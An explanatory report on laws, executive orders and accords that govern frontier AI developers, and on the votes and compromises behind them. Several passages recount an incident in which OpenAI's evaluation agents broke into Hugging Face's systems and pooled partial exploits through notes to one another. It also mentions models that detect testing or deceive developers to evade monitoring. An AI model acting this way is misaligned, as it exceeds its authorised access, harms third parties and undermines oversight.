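# Passing Binding Laws on Frontier AI: Statutes, Treaties and the Votes They Need

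## What does it mean for a legislature to bind AI developers?

Binding laws on frontier AI are court-enforceable rules that control how companies train, test and release frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems near the limit of what anyone can currently build. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all American companies, are among the best-known frontier developers. A few US states and the European Union already have laws that apply to them. The US Congress has passed no general statute, and most of what the federal government has obtained from these companies has been voluntary.

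A legislature binds a developer when it imposes a duty the developer cannot decline and gives an official or court the power to act on a breach. Much of what is called AI regulation does not do both.

### Training, release and the points where a law can act

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In the first stage of training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model on thousands of specialised chips, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the model predicts the text better. Later stages reward the model for good answers and for completing tasks such as writing software. Engineers measure the scale of training by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Several laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations,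 a one followed by 26 zeros. The measure suits legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

Deployment means putting a trained model into use. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back afterward. A developer can also deploy a model internally, letting its own staff and software use it for months before the public hears of it.

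A law can apply at several stages. Before training, it can require a licence, cap the compute or ban certain kinds of system. During training, it can require monitoring, protection of the weights against theft, and reports to a regulator. Before release, it can require tests, an outside audit or official approval. After release, it can require the company to report incidents, shut down a dangerous system or pay for damage.

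Rules that apply only from release don't cover harm a model causes before then. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relays an account by two OpenAI researchers of how their company's AI agents came to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This began in early May 2026, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board for sharing partial exploits. A duty to test before release would have come too late. A rule that applies before training covers such cases, but it has to rely on a forecast of what the model will do.

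### Five forms of constraint

Governments and companies have several instruments to choose from, listed here from weakest to strongest as they work in the United States.

| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company itself; possibly a consumer-protection agency, if the pledge misled the public | The company, at any time |
| Voluntary accord | The signatories, by pressure on one another; possibly the same agency | Any signatory, for itself |
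| Executive order | The president, over federal agencies; over companies only where an existing statute gives the power | The president or a successor, with a signature |
| Statute | Agencies, prosecutors and sometimes private plaintiffs, in court | Congress, by passing another law; a court that finds it unconstitutional |
| Treaty with implementing legislation | Other states, under the treaty; at home, the same authorities as for any statute | The state, by withdrawing; the legislature, by repealing the domestic law |

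Enactment is the process that turns a bill into a statute. Both houses of Congress must pass the same text, and the president must accept it. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can still enact it by a two-thirds vote in each house.

That two-thirds vote is a supermajority, a required share of votes larger than a bare majority. The Senate also usually needs a supermajority, 60 of its 100 members, to end debate on a bill. Such thresholds let a minority block a law that most legislators support, but they also make the law harder to repeal once it has passed.

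Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty's obligations under international law. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present consent. A treaty about AI companies would normally also need implementing legislation, because governments make its promises to each other and domestic officials need a statute to fine a company.

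Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Members of Congress have not settled whether a federal AI law should preempt state laws, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

The short history of the weaker instruments in AI is not encouraging. In July 2023 seven companies made safety commitments to Joe Biden's White House (Axios, *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*, 2023). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the commitments were to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" replaced them (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). Three years later Congress had enacted none, and another president was collecting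 signatures for a shorter text.

Biden followed the commitments with an executive order in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to require frontier developers to share their safety test results with the government, so it bound them while it was in force. Trump rescinded it within hours of returning to office in January 2025, as Loesel (2026) recounts in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*. He didn't need a vote in Congress to end the requirement because Congress had not voted to create it.

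### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super Intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the six were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

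Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

The accord describes four layers of controls and audits. First, a company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats and for whether the models break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that the monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

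The duties on this list are quite respectable, but the verbs are weak. The central sentence opens with "we believe each company should implement". A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that negotiates enforceable security agreements with companies, criticized this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, the official wrote, because no one can show that statements using them are false. A company that never hires an auditor may still sincerely believe that it should. The official found the word "will" only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

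That reading is slightly too harsh, because the longer extracts in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* include a closing statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is closer to a promise. But as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, the accord sets no penalty for breaking it and names no agency to supervise it. The text also doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, whether anyone outside the company will see the results, or what the board must do if the auditor reports a problem.

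The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may still offer a route to enforcement, because it can act against companies that deceive the public. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC could punish signatories that fail to meet their published commitments. This would be easier if the promises were specific, and the companies have since made some that are. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The promise about board committees is weaker, saying only that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January. Outsiders will be able to see which companies miss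 a date, but federal officials will decide whether to act and may choose not to.

The signatories acknowledged that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could do so with fairly modest changes to the text. It would have to replace "should" with "shall", define an independent auditor, and give an agency the power to conduct inspections and impose fines.

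### The executive order on voluntary testing

Four months before the accord, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Unlike the accord, the order is a legal instrument, and it binds the officials to whom Trump addressed it. Within 60 days they "shall" create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The officials must also design a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

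Trump's order therefore obliges agencies to act, but companies' participation is voluntary. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement, and that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

The two documents also apply at different points in a model's life. The accord covers both training and deployment but gives the government no role in the checking. The order involves government testers, but only shortly before release, and its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities.

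Officials presented the finished framework to leading companies at the White House in early August but declined to publish it. According to Nolan's sources, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, doesn't clearly define either condition, and appears to leave out models with published weights. On 9 September, a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

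Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, had used nearly the same phrase in August, and the complaint is a reason to doubt that voluntary measures are harmless. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that the government had already shown, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, that it would put pressure on a developer. A company under such pressure may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. It then faces something like a legal requirement, but without the public text a statute would have or a clear way to challenge it.

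### The case for and against binding law

Much of the case for binding law rests on competition. If two developers would each prefer to spend three more months testing a new model but only one waits, that developer loses customers and investors to the other, and the less tested model reaches the public anyway. Neither can safely slow down alone, even if both would welcome a rule that slowed them together. The sums involved make restraint expensive. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A writer at Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, says a voluntary scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound".

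The other argument is durability, since a company can rewrite its own pledge when keeping it becomes costly, which is when the public needs it. OpenAI itself responded to the June order by calling for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models and for independent audits. The Decoder suspects mixed motives, since large, well-funded companies can bear the cost of such rules more easily than small ones.

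Opponents reply, first, that legislators will get the rules wrong because the technology changes faster than statutes do, and a detailed technical requirement may be obsolete before it takes effect. The Cato Institute therefore prefers the accord, which lets companies adapt their controls and choose their own auditors. The objection is strong against laws that specify how to build or test a model, but much weaker against a law that requires a company to have controls and let a qualified outsider examine them. The National Law Review expects this second approach to age better.

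Delay is another drawback. The June order provided for a 30-day review, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, welcomed the cut because developers could run the shorter review alongside their other preparations for release. "In the AI race, every day counts," he wrote in a post that Federal News Network quoted in *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

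The race Sacks had in mind is largely with China, and competition with China is the opponents' best argument. A US statute can restrict American developers and what foreign ones sell in the United States, but it cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou from training a model. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the law may change who leads without making anyone safer. How much this matters depends on the rule. An audit that runs alongside ordinary work slows American developers very little, while a cap on training compute could slow them a great deal.

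Supporters of strict limits can answer that other countries should accept the same limits, which would require a treaty. Governments are not close to agreeing on one. In November 2026 Canada, France and several other countries joined ten AI companies in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", promising to support independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The declaration is not binding, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that neither the United States nor China has signed it.

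## Which laws already bind frontier developers?

By December 2026, three American states had enacted laws specifically for frontier developers. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union and South Korea regulate the same companies through broader AI laws, and China requires public AI services to register, whatever their size. Most of these laws require a company to explain how it handles danger and then to do what it said it would. The EU and China also give officials a clear way to keep a model from the public. None of the laws expressly lets an official halt a training run.

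### California's SB 53

The other two states copied most of their text from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

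The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

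A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it tests for such risks, what it does about them, how it protects its weights and how it decides whether to release a model. It must then follow that document, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. This makes a company's own safety policy enforceable, unlike the pledges of 2023. But the law sets almost no minimum requirements for what the policy must contain, and a company can delete a commitment if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

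A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Internal use does not count as release, but large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these internal-use summaries through a records request.

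Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of the weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk as defined above. An incident without such harm counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had nothing to report under the law as written.

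Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The leading developers would hardly notice that amount, although a public lawsuit could hurt them more by damaging their reputations. The act also protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers, but it gives no official the power to stop a training run or a release.

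### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that replaced most of it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended law copies California's definitions almost word for word and also adopts its framework and transparency report requirements (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It has no whistleblower protections and does not require an outside audit (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

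New York's RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, will administer the law and can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation.

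One section of the New York act is best understood as a registration rule, although it resembles a licence requirement. It forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the act gives the office no safety grounds for rejecting it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A later legislature could add conditions to the rule.

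Illinois has a similar registration rule and was the first state to require independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, then reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

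These terms settle several questions that the White House accord left open, such as who counts as independent and what outsiders get to see. The auditor has to check whether the developer complies with the act, but doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Much of that compliance consists of following a framework the developer wrote itself, so a developer with a lax framework could pass by following it.

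Registration under the Illinois act begins on 1 January 2027, while the duty to publish a framework and the first audits begin on 1 January 2028. The threshold for catastrophic damage is $1 billion, as in the other two states. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A company must file its statement and pay a fee before it develops or deploys a model, but it does not need the state's approval.

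### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers products from toys to hiring software and has one chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as the model's capabilities or number of users.

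Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice from July 2025 adds detail, such as deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's duties.

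These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Ignoring one of these demands, which the Act calls "requests", can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

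The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it does not approve models before release and has no express power to stop a company from training one. In November 2025 it proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses and give the AI Office a larger role in supervising products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The proposal did not change the Commission's powers described above, the duties for systemic risk or the date on which fines became possible.

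### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety article covers systems whose cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree, and that meet further criteria. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. Such an order could in principle disrupt a release, but the act has no procedure for approving or halting a training run. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

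Since August 2023, China has required any company offering generative AI to the public on the mainland to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes the main chatbots. Companies test their models against large banks of questions, and officials run their own tests before registration. Much of the testing concerns political content, though the standards also cover discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. Officials can keep a chatbot off the market by withholding registration and can suspend one already in use. This is more control over release than any American state has, but a Chinese laboratory can still train a model and use it internally without registering it, because the rules exempt AI that is not offered to the public.

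| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models presumed risky above 10^25, or designated | Developers of systems at 10^26 that meet further criteria |
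| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report at release; summarise internal risks | Same, plus registration | Same, plus registration and audit | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure it | Assess and reduce risks; monitor accidents; report to the ministry |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 if imminent | 72 hours; 24 if imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | None fixed in the act |
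| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Not required; the AI Office can evaluate | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; financial services office for registration | Attorney general | European Commission | Ministry of Science and ICT |
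| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
| Power to stop training or release | Neither | Neither; registration required | No approval needed; registration required | Release only | Can order a company to stop a violation |

### How the compute threshold works

Except in China, whether these laws apply depends heavily on training compute, which engineers estimate with a simple formula:

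training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. To predict a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterward takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

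6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

It is well below the American threshold and almost four times above the European one.

For a model above both, the numbers are guesses, because the leading companies no longer publish them. In a discussion that backslashN (2026) opened in *backslashN's Shortform* on the web forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov supposed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations. He also guessed that Anthropic trained its earlier Opus 4 models on about 60 tokens per active parameter. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those.) If the same ratio holds for Fable, it would have about 910 billion active parameters and 55 trillion training tokens:

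6 × (9.1 × 10^11) × (5.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

Nesov guessed that the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. That would put their training compute at around 7 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold.

### Does the threshold catch the right models?

Nesov and the others on LessWrong were responding to better evidence from Anthropic. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which set out how the company's models had improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN, the company clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Some of these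 models advanced the frontier when they were released.

Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under the state laws, because one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations is enough to qualify, and Nesov thinks the Fable models and perhaps Opus 5.5 are above it. But most duties apply to individual models, so a company need not cover a model below the threshold in its framework, publish a transparency report for it or report its incidents, even if the model is among the most capable in the world. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. The state's whistleblower rules are broader and protect employees of a frontier developer who report catastrophic risks from any of its general-purpose models.

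All three states add the compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to that of the original training run. A company therefore cannot stay under the threshold by training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and treating the next 3 × 10^25 as a separate project. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required compute, so their laws don't cover a small firm that lightly adapts someone else's very large model.

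Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer can train a large model, have it generate text or solutions, and train a smaller model on the results. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability, but the state definitions do not mention the compute used to train the larger model or generate its output. The EU's approach is broader, since the recitals of the AI Act, which guide its interpretation, count compute used to generate synthetic training data. South Korea's act refers to cumulative compute but leaves unclear whether that includes compute used for the larger model or its output.

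Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute threshold in the same way. Nesov estimates that improvements available in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If Fable 5.0 did need 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer could now match it with about 10^26. The state laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so after one more small improvement they would clearly not cover an equally capable model.

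Legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, though the European Parliament and the member states can object.

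### What could replace it

The simplest repair is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from the Chinese news site IT之家. He said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He added that the change would probably cover more Claude models than competitors' models, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule that would affect it most, but the lower threshold would also become outdated.

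A revenue threshold goes out of date much more slowly than a compute threshold, because a more efficient algorithm does not reduce a company's revenue. Regulators can also check revenue in companies' existing accounts. The states already use it to identify large developers, and New York adopted California's $500 million test in its amendment, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A law could go further and cover every general-purpose model from a company above that line. But a well-funded laboratory with no product has no revenue, and it may be building the most dangerous model. A company-wide rule would also cover many harmless models, so the duties would have to vary with the risk.

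Another option is to measure how much compute a company devotes to research, including thousands of experiments that never become a product. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling compute alone speeds progress by about 37%. He concludes that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that this favours limiting research compute. Such a limit would cover research that a per-model threshold misses, but regulators would need detailed knowledge of a company's internal operations to distinguish research from ordinary service to customers.

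OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, this limit would reflect gains from better pretraining algorithms, but it would miss most gains from reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan's figures, as relayed in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored only 137, so a loss limit would have stopped it before the more capable o3. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies' loss figures are hard to compare because they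 split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

Kaplan prefers to combine capability benchmarks after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the company. Capability tests come closest to measuring what the laws target, but they come after training, and Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. California's criteria for revising its definitions favour a test that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, and capability tests fail the first condition. A law could use revenue to decide which companies it covers and capability tests to decide which models need the strictest controls. It would still need a forecast for any duty that begins before training, and compute remains one of the few that an inspector can check.

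## How did those laws pass, and what was given up?

Before California and New York enacted their present laws, their legislatures passed stronger bills fairly easily, but the governors objected. The original bills would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk, while the negotiated laws mostly require companies to describe their precautions. Illinois later adopted one of the provisions they had dropped. In Utah, a bill failed even though it did not ban any releases.

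### The bill California's governor vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version that would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department to review a yearly certification from each developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes amendments that put the division under a new board and added outside audits. Fortune (2024) reported that further amendments had removed the proposed regulator by late August. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models stayed in the bill, but its main job was to approve yearly updates to the compute thresholds.

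The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to have protections in place for the weights, a written safety protocol that set out its tests, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. If a company published its weights, it did not have to shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

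Before putting the model to use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model committing serious crimes with little human oversight; or a comparably grave harm. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Developers would not have needed official approval before a release, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an order against any violation. A court might have used such an order to stop a training run that a company had begun without a protocol or a way to shut it down.

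The bill also required a yearly outside audit starting in 2026 and incident reports within 72 hours. It required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to identify customers who could train a covered model, and to be able to cut those customers off.

Much of the opposition concerned liability. The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm. If a developer failed to do so, the attorney general could sue for damages, including punitive damages. If the violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, the maximum penalty would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

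The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to an online encyclopedia's entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its harms. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He warned in his veto message that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

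Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also said that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large models, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that a state might have to act without Congress.

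The complaint about size holds up fairly well, given what has since happened to the 10^26 threshold. But it is an odd reason for a veto, because it supports a broader law. A year later Newsom signed a law with the same compute threshold plus a revenue test, which exempts smaller companies from most of the duties. The new law addressed his worry about burdens on developers but not his worry about small models.

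The legislature did not try to override the veto. An override would have needed two thirds of each house, or 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, enough for an override, but it had received only 48 in the Assembly.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, published in June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies should disclose how they handle risk, outsiders should check, employees should be able to report dangers safely, and the state should collect reports of things that go wrong.

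Bommasani and colleagues argued for disclosure by citing the tobacco industry, which had suppressed research into the harm its products did. AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else does, and a government that cannot see their findings will legislate without that knowledge. Bommasani and colleagues also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation, and models could often detect when they were being tested.

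Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out these recommendations. The bill kept SB 1047's published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the checks on customers of computing clusters, the board and the claim for damages.

Amendments on 5 September 2025, eight days before the final vote, cut the bill further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes and explains that they were meant to address opponents' concerns. Wiener gave up independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors, including outside testers, lost whistleblower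 protection.

Two of these changes went against the advice the bill was supposed to follow. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended third-party evaluation and cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Three trade groups, including TechNet, which represents technology executives, quoted the caution about thresholds in a letter asking for amendments. They wanted the bill to cover small developers of risky models too, and they asked for lighter penalties and 60 days to correct a violation before any fine.

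The September amendments also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Under SB 1047, an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face under that wording, if the model was large enough for the bill to cover.

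In one respect SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047, the bill it replaced. SB 1047 reserved its heavy penalties for safety violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a small fine when a large developer fails to follow its own framework, even if the failure causes neither.

The California Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to its *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). It had passed SB 1047 by almost the same margin, so a year of concessions had won over hardly any senators. But the concessions did persuade the governor, who signed the bill later that month, and turned Anthropic's guarded approval into open support.

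### New York's two versions of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a near-unanimous vote in the Senate, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. An introduced version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* had a section on employees' rights, which had been removed by the time the bill passed.

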